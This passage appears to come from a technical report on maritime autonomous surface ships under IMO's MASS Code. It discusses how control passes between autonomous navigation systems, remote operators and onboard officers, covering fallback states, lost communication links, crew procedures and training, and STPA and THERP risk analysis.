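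Because control is switched on board, a designer can make sure that the ship accepts commands from only one source at a time, but nobody can guarantee that the display ashore is right at every moment. The display should therefore show when the ship last confirmed who was in control, and the ship's system should treat an operator as absent if it has received no signal from them for a set time.

The rules for command are in paragraph 14.2.1. Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. When command passes to a remote operations centre, within one, or between two, the new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

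Transferring command of an unfamiliar ship could easily take an hour or more, which is too slow for an emergency. It is better to leave the master in place and transfer only the helm and the watch. The Code makes this possible by allowing onboard crew and remote operators to share watchkeeping if the lines of authority are clear.

The master should be on board if anybody else is, and this rule could force a change of master at an awkward time. Read literally, it means two technicians who board an uncrewed ship to repair a radar need a master with them. Command would then pass from the shore to the ship, the one direction the provision on time and familiarity doesn't mention. This may be an oversight, perhaps because the drafters assumed that a master on board would already know the ship. A company should give that master the same time to prepare as in the handovers the provision does mention.

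### When more than one person could take over

A ship may have both an officer on board and an operator ashore who could answer a takeover request. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, studied this problem for ships at the second degree of autonomy in IMO's earlier classification, which are remotely controlled and have seafarers on board. They found it unclear how control should move between shore operators, the autonomous navigation system and the crew, and considered this a new risk to safe navigation.

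Zhang and colleagues reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships, designed a questionnaire from the results and put it to captains and researchers. From the review, they identified 11 situations in which control would switch, and for each they suggested a person or system to take over and a process for doing so. They also set out an order of priority among those who might take over. They combined the results into a framework that they offer as a reference for regulators.

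Such a list is useful because it makes designers decide in advance who should respond. But guidelines and questionnaires only show what experts think should happen, and don't test who would navigate better. There are also good reasons for either choice, since the officer on board has the better view and the remote operator may be ready sooner.

Under the illustrative times used earlier, a remote operator busy with another ship needs just under four minutes, and an officer asleep on board needs six and a half. If the time budget is five minutes, the operator should take over. But if fog has hidden the traffic from the cameras, or the link is failing, the operator may never get an adequate picture, so the officer is the better choice despite arriving later. Slowing the ship could give the officer the extra minute and a half. A fixed order of priority would be wrong in one of these cases, so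 the ANS should choose according to the conditions and show both people whom it has chosen.

One compromise is for the operator to take over first and pass control to the officer when the officer reaches the bridge. This gives the ship a navigator sooner but requires two transfers in a few minutes, and the second may come in the middle of a turn. If so, the officer should wait until the manoeuvre is over before taking control, as in an ordinary change of watch, and can meanwhile keep a look-out and tell the operator about anything the cameras have missed.

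Both people may also accept control at almost the same moment. The system that handles the changeover on the ship has to give control to one of them and promptly notify the other that they don't have it. Otherwise two navigators will each think they are steering, and one of them will be wrong, as the officer on the *Manawanui* was.

### Who answers for the ship before anyone accepts

Suppose an autonomous navigation system calls an officer to take control at 02:14, the officer accepts at 02:17, and the ship collides with another at 02:18. For the three minutes between the call and the acceptance, nobody had agreed to take over.

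Under the Code, the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and in every mode, so there is no gap in command. But the master may have been asleep too, and the Code does not specify who had the duty to keep watch during those three minutes.

The law is even less settled. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, distinguishes the master's operational responsibility, the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate the software, and legal liability. The Code assigns operational responsibility and provides for mechanisms to ensure accountability, but leaves liability to other law. Leite Neves da Luz worries less about nobody being responsible than about a "capability gap", in which the responsible person, like the sleeping master in the example, lacks the information, time, authority or means to discharge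 that responsibility.

The officer could become responsible as soon as the ANS calls. This would leave no interval without a watchkeeper and would give officers a strong reason to hurry. But it would also make them responsible before they have seen the traffic or can steer the ship. The Code provides for ample time and sufficient information to "assume responsibility", which suggests that its drafters meant responsibility to pass later.

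If the duty passes only when the officer accepts control, the officer is protected from this but has a reason to delay. An officer who sees from the display that a collision is probably unavoidable would be in a better legal position by not pressing the button, even if a late turn could reduce the impact. The company has the opposite incentive, and could design the system to prompt the officer to accept early so that the record shows a human in control at the moment of collision.

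Dividing the duty would be fairer. Once called, the officer would have to respond promptly. After accepting control, the officer would be responsible for their own decisions, judged by what they could have known and done in the time they had. The company would be responsible for how the ANS steered until it released control and for whether the call came early enough, and could make a claim against the manufacturer if the system was defective. In the example, the officer had control for one minute, so the main question would be why the ANS did not call sooner.

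This proposal is not current law, and national courts may well decide otherwise. Leite Neves da Luz expects that practice under the non-mandatory Code may shape what administrations and industry consider reasonable. Companies should therefore write the division into their procedures before an accident forces a court to work it out.

Any such rule depends on good records. Leite Neves da Luz argues that investigators must be able to determine whether intervention was realistically possible, and recommends testing overrides under time pressure during the experience-building phase and studying those that fail. The Court of Inquiry had to infer the *Manawanui*'s mode from how its thrusters moved. An ANS should directly record the time of each of the six states, what the navigator's display showed, and every movement of the controls, including those that weren't connected.

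## What the ship does if nobody takes over in time

A takeover request can go unanswered, for example because the officer on call is ill or sleeps through the alarm. The ship keeps moving in the meantime, and the autonomous navigation system (ANS) can only do what its designers chose beforehand.

### Fallback state, fallback response and contingency plan

Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance software fails a mile from a sandbank. The ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, so it slows, stops and holds position with its thrusters. Holding position under control is its fallback state. IMO defines the fallback response as the actions and procedures to enter that state, stay in it safely and eventually recover from it. Here the response includes slowing down, notifying the crew and remote operators, and restarting the software. If the wind then rises until the thrusters can't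 keep the ship off the sandbank, the ship has gone beyond its fallback state. This activates a contingency plan, under which the company might order a tug and warn nearby traffic.

Under paragraph 8.4 of the MASS Code, designers should define the ship's response in advance, in a form that can be tested. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea until the ship is back within its envelope. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at all times in normal operation. If the ship uses these states in a set order, the record that accompanies its certificate should state that order.

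The Code is less clear in its chapter on system design, which describes a fallback state as operating "at a reduced performance level". That sounds more like a degraded state. A manufacturer could cite that description to count continuing with one radar as a fallback, even though the ship may never have left its envelope.

### Minimum risk and tolerable risk

Classification societies long used another term in their guidance, "minimum risk condition". DNV used it in its guideline for autonomous vessels, and its newer AROS class notations build on that guideline, according to Offshore Energy. An earlier study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes the condition as a "safe(r)" state beyond the normal and abnormal ones.

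People disagree about whether the new term changed anything. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025), which DNV staff wrote for the agency, treats it as a new name with the same definition. But Solvang (2026), in *Regulatory Development & Risk Based Approval*, lists the change among the achievements of Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian manufacturer of ship systems. He calls the old requirement onerous and expected it to have "a significant financial impact" on the company. He also argues that it would have been stricter than the rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. The comparison with cars is odd because the car industry's own standard vocabulary includes a "minimal risk condition".

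Read literally, the MASS Code's "fallback state" is a looser requirement than the older "minimum risk condition" in ordinary cases but a stricter one in the worst cases, which may explain the disagreement. If a ship can either stop or continue slowly, and both are tolerable but stopping is slightly safer, a minimum risk condition means stopping, whereas the Code would allow either. After a blackout close to rocks, every option may carry an intolerable risk. The least bad option would still be a minimum risk condition, but none would qualify as a fallback state, because under the Code being in one "should not result in an intolerable risk". The Code also leaves a good deal to flag states, because IMO defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

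### Why a ship can't pull over

Unlike a car stopped on the hard shoulder, a stopped ship is still in traffic and drifts with the wind and current. At 2 knots, it drifts 12 nautical miles in six hours. Holding position takes continuous power and suitable thrusters. An ordinary cargo ship with one propeller and one rudder can't hold position for long, because the rudder needs water flowing past it to work.

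The ship also has to stay predictable. Officers on other ships plan their manoeuvres around its present course and speed, so a sudden stop can make a safe encounter unsafe. Under the collision regulations, a stopped ship with a working engine is still under way and may still have to give way. The regulations provide signals for a vessel "not under command", meaning one that can't manoeuvre as required because of some exceptional circumstance. It is arguable whether a ship with working engines but no navigator qualifies, and the MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

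Each of the main options is safe in some conditions and dangerous in others.

| Option | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | The water ahead is clear, or another ship has to give way and is doing so | The ship itself has to give way, or there is land ahead |
| Slow down | There is room astern and no other ship is relying on the present speed | A ship is about to pass astern or is following closely |
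| Stop | The water is open and traffic is light | The ship would drift into danger or block a channel |
| Hold position | Power and thrusters are sound and the weather is moderate | The fault is in the power or thrusters, or the wind is too strong for them |
| Anchor | The ship is almost stopped in fairly shallow water with a good seabed | The water is deep, the ship is moving fast, or there are cables below |
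| Follow a safe track | The ship's position is reliable and somebody has checked the track | The position is what has failed, or other ships are on the track |

### A crossing ship in the open sea

Slowing down can cause a near miss, even though it looks like the most cautious of these. For example, a ship is heading north at 12 knots and its officer doesn't answer. Another ship, 4.2 miles away on the port bow, is heading east at 12 knots, and the two will collide in 15 minutes if neither changes course or speed. The other ship has to give way, and turns 20° to starboard to pass astern. The CPA formula, with the same rate of slowing as in the sample message, gives these results.

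| What the first ship does | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.74 miles |
| Slows to 6 knots | 0.07 miles |
| Stops completely | 0.29 miles |

When the first ship slows to 6 knots, the two ships would pass about 120 metres apart instead of at a comfortable distance. The officer on the other ship would probably notice and turn further, but a change of speed is harder to see than a change of course, especially at night.

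If the other ship comes from starboard, the autonomous ship has to give way, so holding its course is dangerous. In fog, neither ship has the right to hold its course, and slowing down is usually correct. A good fallback therefore depends on which rule applies, which the ANS may no longer be able to work out. If it can no longer track nearby traffic, the safest time to slow down is before any other ship comes close.

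The ship can't hold its course indefinitely either. If the other ship does nothing, the regulations allow the stand-on ship to act and eventually require it to, so the fallback needs a second step for when the ship must act.

### A narrow channel with a ship behind

In a dredged channel, the danger is more likely to come from astern. If two ships are making 10 knots half a mile apart and the one ahead stops at an even rate in six minutes, it travels another half mile. The following ship's officer takes two minutes to react, and the ship then takes 12 minutes to stop. It travels 1.3 miles in that time but has only 1.0 before it reaches the first ship. If the first ship also takes 12 minutes to stop, the second stops about 300 metres behind it, so the slower stop is safer.

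It is usually better still not to stop in the channel. The ship can slow down, keeping enough speed to steer, and continue to a waiting area or anchorage that its designers have chosen in advance, while warning other traffic by radio. This works only if the ship's navigation system has the correct position. A ship with the *Royal Majesty*'s fault would run aground while its own chart showed it exactly on the safe track.

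Anchoring may then be the least bad option. The regulations require ships to avoid it in a narrow channel if they can, because wind and current can swing an anchored ship across the fairway.

### A blackout near a lee shore

A lee shore is a coast that the wind is blowing towards. A ship that loses all power two miles off one will ground in an hour if it drifts at 2 knots, but in only 20 minutes at 6 knots. The higher speed is realistic in a storm. The *Viking Sky* drifted towards the Norwegian coast at 6 to 7 knots. Its crew dropped both anchors, but they didn't hold.

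In a blackout, the ship can't hold position, follow a track or use its engine to stop. It still has forward speed for the first few minutes, and larger ships have emergency power for the steering gear. The ANS should turn away from the shore immediately, while the rudder still works, and call the crew at the same time. An officer or engineer can help more by restarting a generator than by taking the helm.

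After that, the last option is to anchor. IMO asks that anchoring arrangements work autonomously or remotely in a fallback state, so the release needs its own stored power in case of a blackout. The anchor also needs enough chain for the depth. A 275-metre chain is nearly seven times the depth in 40 metres of water, which is generous, but less than three times the depth in 100 metres, which is unlikely to hold in a storm. Classification societies size anchors for temporary mooring in sheltered water, not for stopping a drifting ship off an exposed coast.

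IMO says that the power supply should be able to keep the ship in its fallback states, but in a blackout the ship loses that supply. Keeping enough distance from shore is more reliable protection. If a tug needs three hours to arrive, a ship that drifts at 2 knots has to stay at least 6 nautical miles from shore, and one that drifts at 6 knots has to stay at least 18. Many coastal routes run closer than that, so their operational envelopes should exclude strong onshore winds unless people on board can restore power.

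### Why a long list of fallbacks can mislead

Kvinnesland and colleagues give an example fallback chain with eight steps. The autonomous navigation system first tries to steer clear, then to hold position. Next, a remote operator can set a heading and speed or order the ship to hold position. If necessary, the system idles the thrusters while it waits for the operator, who can then steer with a joystick through a backup controller or control each thruster through a second backup controller. The last step is to shut the thrusters down and prepare for anchoring or a tow.

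Most of these eight steps use the same thrusters, so if the thrusters fail, only the last step may be left. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore count a measure as protection only if it doesn't depend on whatever has already failed. They also require each measure to handle the original problem even if the earlier ones did nothing.

Navigation errors are different because the ship may be fully controllable but going the wrong way. The outcome then depends on how many independent ways there are to detect the error. The *Royal Majesty* could have had all eight steps and still run aground, because no person or system on board recognised that the ship needed them.

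### When the link to shore is lost

If a ship loses its link to the remote operations centre (ROC), its request for someone to take over can't get through, so it has to detect the loss itself and act alone. Chapter 17 of the MASS Code says that connectivity should keep its full capacity after any single failure and suit each phase of the voyage. If capacity falls, the most important data should get through first, so in practice a takeover request should displace camera pictures if necessary. The ship and the ROC should monitor the link, and there should be measures for its loss, including entering a fallback state "when necessary".

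The hard part is deciding how long the ship should wait for a lost communication link to return before it acts on its own. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, which could be one long outage or about 260 outages of ten seconds each. A ship that stops after five seconds without a signal would stop once for the long outage but about 260 times for the short ones. A ship that waits two minutes would ignore the short outages, but at 15 knots it would travel half a nautical mile before reacting to a long one.

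If the ship loses its link to the remote operator, how long it can wait before responding depends on who was navigating. If the operator was steering by hand, something on board has to take the helm within seconds. If the autonomous navigation system was navigating and the operator was only on call, the ship can still navigate but can't call the operator for help. It could probably carry on for hours in mid-ocean but should wait outside a busy strait. It makes more sense to narrow the ship's operational envelope when the link is lost than to stop the ship every time.

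The ship's response also depends on the work it is doing. In February 2026, according to Solvang, *Reach Remote 1* was operating in the North Sea, with the vessel controlled from Horten and its underwater vehicle from Haugesund. A vessel with an underwater vehicle deployed may have to hold position even where sailing clear would otherwise be safer.

Two independent communication links protect against a single failure but not against a blackout or a jammer that disables both. If a security incident cuts communication, IMO says the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure communication and control return. This is sensible, but it could give an attacker an easy way to stop a ship where they choose. A fallback that takes the ship to safer water is harder to exploit than one that always stops it where it is.

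Ships on rivers and canals have little room for any of this. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, the MARIN study for the Dutch government, single out total loss of the data connection as a critical concern. They broke navigation into goals and tasks, asked what could go wrong if an operator ashore performed them while the wheelhouse was empty, and identified 11 main risks. They therefore want a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback.

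Schipper and Hijdra don't accept an empty wheelhouse without a fallback, even though they assume that the boatmaster on board is qualified, free of fatigue and entitled to take back control at any time. These generous assumptions make their conclusion stronger than it may look. However, their study is a risk analysis and didn't test lost links, and they leave room for a company to prove that its connection is good enough.

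Under their condition, a remotely controlled vessel needs some autonomy before its crew can leave the wheelhouse. A track pilot, which steers an inland vessel along a set line, provides only part of that autonomy, because it can keep the vessel in the channel but may not avoid an oncoming barge.

### Japanese designs with and without a crew

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has published an unusually detailed example of a crewed ship's fallback. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* defines fallback as countermeasures to minimise risk when the automation can't work properly or has left its operational design domain (ODD). This is broader than IMO's use of the word, and it means a person taking over counts as a fallback.

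The example is a 45-metre ferry. Its system plans each manoeuvre and waits for the crew to approve it. A separate management system checks whether the ferry is within its ODD, which has these limits among others:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Up to 8 ships within 3 miles |
| Wind | 7 metres per second |
| Wave height | 1.5 metres |
| Visibility | At least 500 metres |

When the ferry goes outside these limits, an alarm sounds and the crew switch to manual control by a set procedure. They can also force the switch whenever they see a need. Since they are supposed to monitor the system and the surroundings constantly, they should already know roughly what is happening.

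The response procedure includes no automatic manoeuvre for when nobody takes over, although the Japan Ship Technology Research Association's list of hazards includes crew who doze off, don't understand an alarm, or can't respond when a fallback is necessary. With the ferry moving at 12 knots, the crew would have 81 seconds to deal with an obstacle that appeared ahead at the 500-metre limit of visibility.

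The shipping company NYK first divided the work in a similar way. In its action planning system, APExS, the computer carries out manoeuvres with the crew's approval. NYK (2020) worked with the classification society ClassNK to verify the safety of the system's conditions of use and fallback systems. For ships without a crew, NYK's *Efforts toward practical crewless maritime autonomous surface ships by 2025* (2020) describes plans for a fleet operation centre and for remote operation in an emergency.

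NYK and its partners then extended the system into APExS-auto, which a consortium used in a demonstration in February and March 2022. NYK's *Fully Autonomous Ship Framework Obtains AiP from Classification Societies* (2022) reports that ClassNK and Bureau Veritas approved the concept design. ABS (2023) later approved the framework in principle, which covers work on board and supervision from a remote centre.

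When the emergency operator is ashore, the communication link becomes the weak point, because remote operation depends on it. NYK's 2022 announcement doesn't describe what the ship does if the link fails. An approval in principle shows that a classification society found the concept acceptable, but it doesn't show that a finished ship falls back safely.

### Call first or fall back first?

The Japanese ferry relies on calling a person first. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a version with a time limit. A grounding alarm alerts the remote operator, who decides whether to hold position or steer clear. If the operator doesn't react within a set time, the autonomous navigation system holds position.

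If the ship calls a person before starting its fallback, that person may find a better answer than any the designers prepared, such as agreeing on a manoeuvre by radio. Calling first also avoids unnecessary stops, which can be dangerous. But it depends on the call arriving, the ship being safe while it waits, and the person being ready before it is too late to start the fallback. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider supervision by someone who waits for an alarm best suited to cases with enough time. In many scenarios, their method rates the safeguards one level less effective with this kind of supervision than with someone who watches continuously.

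The alternative is for the ship to enter the fallback at once and then call the navigator, who takes over in a calmer situation. This gives a sleepy officer more time and doesn't depend on anyone answering. It assumes that the ANS can choose a safe fallback even though something has just gone wrong with it or its surroundings, and that the equipment for the fallback still works. It also makes false alarms more disruptive. A monitor with a false-call rate of 1% per hour would needlessly slow or stop a continuously autonomous ship about every four days.

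The time available often decides between them. If the danger is at a distance *d*, the ship needs a distance *s* to stop, and the designer wants a margin *m*, then a ship at speed *v* can wait for at most

(*d* − *s* − *m*) / *v*.

Suppose a ship is heading at 12 knots for a shoal 3 miles away, needs 1.6 miles and 16 minutes to stop, and should stay half a mile clear of the shoal. It can wait four and a half minutes before it must begin to stop. The next table uses the illustrative takeover times from earlier.

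| Navigator | Ready after | If the ship calls first and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Officer on the bridge | 1 min 30 s | Takes over with 3 minutes to spare |
| Remote operator busy with another ship | 3 min 50 s | Takes over with 40 seconds to spare |
| Officer asleep in a cabin | 6 min 30 s | Is ready 2 minutes after the ship has begun to stop |

The sleeping officer would take over with the ship moving at about 10.5 knots, 1.7 miles from the shoal. If the ship had begun to stop when it called the officer, it would be moving at about 7 knots, 2 miles from the shoal, when the officer took over. With that officer on call, the ship will have to begin its fallback alone either way, so it might as well begin early.

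In both positions, the ship should call the navigator immediately. They differ over whether it should change course or speed before anybody answers. In open water with no ships nearby, slowing down delays the ship by a few minutes and is easy to reverse, so the ship should slow down before it gets an answer. If another ship is about to pass astern or is following closely, the ship should keep its course and speed while it waits for the navigator, but only for the time it has calculated. After a blackout near a lee shore, it should act without waiting.

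A navigator may well arrive halfway through a fallback, so the top of the display should show that a fallback is under way. The transfer should be bumpless here too, so that a ship that has slowed to 7 knots stays at 7 knots until the navigator orders something else.

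## Procedures, training and proof that a handover will work

When an ANS alerts a navigator at night, much of the outcome depends on what the company has already done. The company chooses who sleeps near the bridge, how much rest they get, how often they practise and whether to test the whole handover sequence on real people.

### Who answers the call

Under chapter 11 of IMO's MASS Code, a company's safety management system should contain procedures for every foreseeable mode of operation. Chapter 14 covers manning and training. British companies also have a voluntary code, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), written mainly for craft under 24 metres long. A ninth version has since come out as a "Guide to Best Practice". It has no legal status, but some manufacturers' clients insist on compliance, according to the society's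 *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)* web page. The table compares the MASS Code with the 2024 British code's chapters on remote centres, testing and operators.

| Decision | MASS Code | British code | What neither specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on call | The manning document states which posts are on board and which are ashore | A remote centre stands by as immediate fallback for a fully autonomous craft | Who is on call at each hour |
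| How far from the controls | "Ample time" to take over | The operator can take control at any time | A maximum distance or response time |
| How rested | Sufficient hours of rest, and manning that allows for fatigue | Fatigue policies, with special attention to work between midnight and six | When somebody may be on call again after a broken night |
| Who gets the next call | The master receives alerts at all times | Operators learn to respond to a colleague's incapacity | The order of calls and the delay between them |
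| How many ships per operator | A watchkeeping plan for the centre, approved by each flag state | Enough people for peak workload | A number, or a method for finding one |
| How control goes back | Criteria for changing mode, and conditions for starting each system | A formal plan for every transfer | How far inside its limits the ship must be |

Not everyone in a remote operations centre may take over every ship. In the Society of Maritime Industries' scheme, a remote watchkeeper can relieve the master or operator for a meal, but may handle collision avoidance only in daylight, good visibility and open sea with little traffic. An ANS is most likely to hand over control in the opposite conditions. If fog comes down during the meal, the watchkeeper isn't allowed to handle collision avoidance, so the master or operator has to stay close enough to the controls to take over.

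Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency is trying out a voluntary certificate for remote operators. Under its *RO Certification Framework*, the certificate determines the role, vessel and area for which its holder may keep watch. A ship's call list should therefore include only people certified for that ship in the waters where it will be.

It is better to limit how far an on-call officer may go from the bridge by response time than by metres. An officer who goes forward to look at the anchor gear on a 300-metre ship needs about four minutes to walk back, plus time to climb any stairs, and may not hear the alarm from there.

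Rest on call differs from ordinary rest because a call-out can interrupt it. Engineers have been on call at night for decades on ships with unattended engine rooms, and the STCW standards already entitle them to compensatory rest if a call-out disturbs them. The same standards allow officers to split their daily rest into at most two periods, one of them at least six hours long. If an officer is off duty from 22:00 to 06:00 but spends an hour on the bridge from 01:30, the two remaining periods are three and a half hours each, so somebody else should take the officer's morning watch. A company that has cut the crew because the bridge is often empty may have nobody to do it.

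The delay before the ANS calls a second person follows from the time budget. If the budget is *B*, the second person needs *T*₂ to take over and decide, and the company wants a margin *M*, the ANS can wait for the first person for at most

*B* − *T*₂ − *M*.

If 12 minutes are available, the back-up needs six and a half and the margin is two, the system can wait at most three and a half minutes before calling the back-up. Calling both people at once would be safer, but every false alarm would then wake two people instead of one. A fair compromise is to call the back-up if the first person hasn't acknowledged the alarm within a minute.

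The number of ships per operator is the hardest figure to set, because ships are approved individually. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate manning document for each, and the same operator could be listed as available in five of them. IMO therefore asks for a master plan for the whole centre, which every flag state involved must approve. The rule is sensible, but the plan will help only if it covers the most demanding hour of the week. A company can make that hour easier by staggering its ships' arrivals in busy waters.

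### Giving the ship back

Handing control back to the autonomous system may be harder than it looks, because the officer may well be tired and want to go back to bed. It looks easier than taking control because the danger has passed and nobody is in a hurry.

For example, the coastal cargo ship with one working radar may navigate itself in thick fog with up to five other ships within six miles. Its officer took over when there were seven. Once the count falls to five, the ship is back inside its operational envelope and the officer could return control at once. But if a sixth ship then came within range, the ANS would call the officer back just as they were preparing to rest.

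Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at different temperatures. The company could likewise let the ANS resume only when there are three ships or fewer and it predicts no more than five in the next hour. The officer would sleep a little less that night but would be much less likely to be woken twice.

The officer also has to update the system before handing back control. Suppose the officer has agreed by radio to let a ferry pass ahead, even though the ferry must keep clear under the collision regulations. The ANS has no record of the conversation, so if it resumes control it may hold its course, as the regulations normally require. The officer should either enter the agreement into the system or keep control until the ferry has passed.

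After checking that the ANS is steering, the officer should stay for a few minutes and compare the ships on its display with those on the radar and outside the window. Before the bridge is empty again, the ANS should make a test call to whoever is next on the list. That may be somebody else, because the officer now needs rest.

### Keeping navigators in practice

Bainbridge expected automation to cause skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had just after training. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person was then worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. The losses were larger on mental tasks than on physical ones.

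A study of airline pilots found a similar pattern. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble working out what to do next, recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

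These results suggest that in many planned manual periods, navigators would practise the wrong skill. An hour of steering by hand in mid-ocean exercises the skill that fades least. Navigators need practice at judging several ships at once and choosing a turn, which means taking the ship through moderate traffic. The ANS can act as a backup, sounding a warning if the navigator's plan would bring the ship too close to another. This reverses the usual roles, and the company gives up some of the hours it bought the system to save.

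Drills give people more practice at following the procedure than at using judgment. IMO wants onboard crew and remote operators to train together for emergencies and system failures. The Society of Maritime Industries recommends drills "at regular intervals" and says operators should record them. Neither specifies how often to hold them. Monthly drills would be a reasonable start, because crews already have to hold fire and abandon-ship drills that often.

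An announced drill is a weak test because everybody is already awake and dressed. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared pilots who practised with unpredictable and varied problems in a simulator with pilots who practised in a more predictable way. The first group coped better with a surprise afterwards. Simulator sessions for navigators should therefore not always begin with a takeover request. In some sessions the ANS should work perfectly, and in others it should fail without alerting anybody.

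The evidence for these remedies comes from aviation, where crews have less time and train far more often, so the benefit at sea could be larger or smaller. The remedies still seem likely enough to help that they are worth adopting, since simulator time costs much less than a collision.

Formal training for remote operators is also being developed. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Training Descriptor* combines classroom, practical and simulator work with experience in service. The Society of Maritime Industries recommends that each operating company also compare its crew's training with the hazards in each part of its own voyages. If a voyage passes through a strait with fishing boats at night, and nobody has practised taking over in those conditions, the company has found a gap that a generic course might not fill.

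Paragraph 14.5.1 of the MASS Code could let skills fade unnoticed, because it allows flag states to accept remote operating experience in place of sea service when a person renews a certificate. This is fair for operators who regularly navigate their ships, but others could build up the required months by watching an ANS without ever having to take over. Since the ship logs who was in control, a flag state could ask for hours spent navigating rather than total hours on duty.

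### Looking for unsafe orders

Before a ship can operate this way, the company has to convince a flag state that it will be as safe as a conventional ship. IMO's approval process moves from preliminary design to approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. Risk assessment continues through most of the process. IMO lists several methods for the assessment, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

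STPA starts from orders, or "control actions", and looks for circumstances in which an order would be dangerous even if every part works, whereas many older methods start from a part that breaks. This suits handovers well because they can go wrong without any equipment failing, as on the *Manawanui*, whose thrusters had no fault.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what feedback comes back. Next they examine how each order could be unsafe, and finally they look for reasons somebody might give it anyway.

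In the earlier example of the fogbound cargo ship, the loss is a collision and the hazard is passing too close to another ship. The officer can order the ANS to resume control, and the ANS sends commands to the rudder and engine. The officer gets feedback from the system's display, the radar and the window. Under STPA, the officer's order could be unsafe in four ways.

| Type of unsafe action | Example for "resume control" |
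|---|---|
| Somebody fails to give the order when it is necessary | The officer leaves the bridge without returning control, and nobody is navigating |
| Somebody gives the order when it is dangerous | The officer returns control while the fog and traffic are beyond the system's limits |
| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The officer returns control halfway through a turn |
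| The order stops too soon or lasts too long | The officer releases a button that has to be held down before the transfer is complete |

Suppose the analysts examine the case of the officer who returns control to the ANS in too much fog and traffic. The basic safety requirement is that the ANS must not resume control outside the ship's envelope. The analysts then ask why a competent officer would try to hand control back in those conditions.

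| Why it might happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The traffic count covers only ships with AIS and misses small boats | Count unidentified radar echoes as well |
| The fog sensor is high on the mast, above a low bank of fog | Compare it with the range at which the cameras can see known objects |
| The officer is exhausted and expects the fog to lift | Refuse the order until conditions have stayed within limits for 20 minutes |

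The last remedy creates a new danger, because an officer who presses the button and walks out may not notice that the ANS has rejected the handover. The ship then has no navigator, which is the first unsafe action in the earlier table. The analysts have to add another requirement, such as a loud alarm if the officer leaves the bridge while still in control. Tracing each fix to the next problem is tedious, but it provides much of the analysis's value.

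STPA doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, and its results depend heavily on who takes part in the analysis. IMO asks for people with relevant expertise, which for a handover should include some of the officers the system will wake.

### Putting numbers on human error

To estimate how often people will make mistakes, engineers often use the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for American nuclear power plants. The analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each in a set of tables. They then adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress and combine the steps in a tree of possible outcomes.

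Suppose an officer has a 1% chance of misreading the steering mode, and stress makes this five times as likely, or 5%. If a second person with the same 5% chance of error checks the display, and the two make mistakes independently, both will misread it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases.

But the second person is looking at the same screen in the same emergency, and probably expects the first to be right. THERP allows for this. If the first person has made an error, and the analyst judges the dependence between them to be high, the second person's chance of making it too is

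(1 + *p*) / 2,

where *p* is the probability of error without any dependence. Here that is 52.5%, so both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, which is ten times the independent figure. The second check has only halved the risk. On the *Manawanui*, two people on the bridge discussed machinery breakdowns while the autopilot was steering.

*A Probabilistic Model of Human Error Assessment for Autonomous Cargo Ships* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines THERP with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The diagram can show a single cause, such as fatigue, affecting several steps.

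In an invented example, an officer is badly fatigued in 20% of calls. A fatigued officer has a 20% chance of answering late and a 20% chance of choosing a poor manoeuvre, while for a rested officer each chance is 2%. Before the call, the chance of a poor manoeuvre is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 5.6%. If the officer answers late, the chance that they are fatigued rises from 20% to 71% (0.04 / 0.056), and the chance of a poor manoeuvre rises to about 15%. A late answer is therefore a good reason to call a second officer, even if the first is now on the way.

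The input data are the weak point, because the tables in THERP came from nuclear control rooms and expert judgment, and analysts often have to fill gaps with more judgment. In the Trondheim experiment, six of the 16 people given 20 seconds' notice did not take control in time. An analyst who had put the probability of that failure at 1% would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly 40. Such estimated probabilities are better for comparing two designs than for proving that one of them is safe.

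### When everything fails together

If each of the handover's five links works 95% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole handover works only about 77% of the time. But a blackout can disable the sensors, the cabin speaker, the display and the steering in the same second, so the links don't fail independently. Suppose a blackout defeats all five links in 4% of calls, and otherwise each link fails independently only 1% of the time. Each link still works about 95% of the time (0.96 × 0.99), but all five work together in about 91% of calls (0.96 × 0.99⁵).

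The overall figure has improved because the failures now happen on the same few occasions instead of being spread out, but the handover now fails in every blackout.

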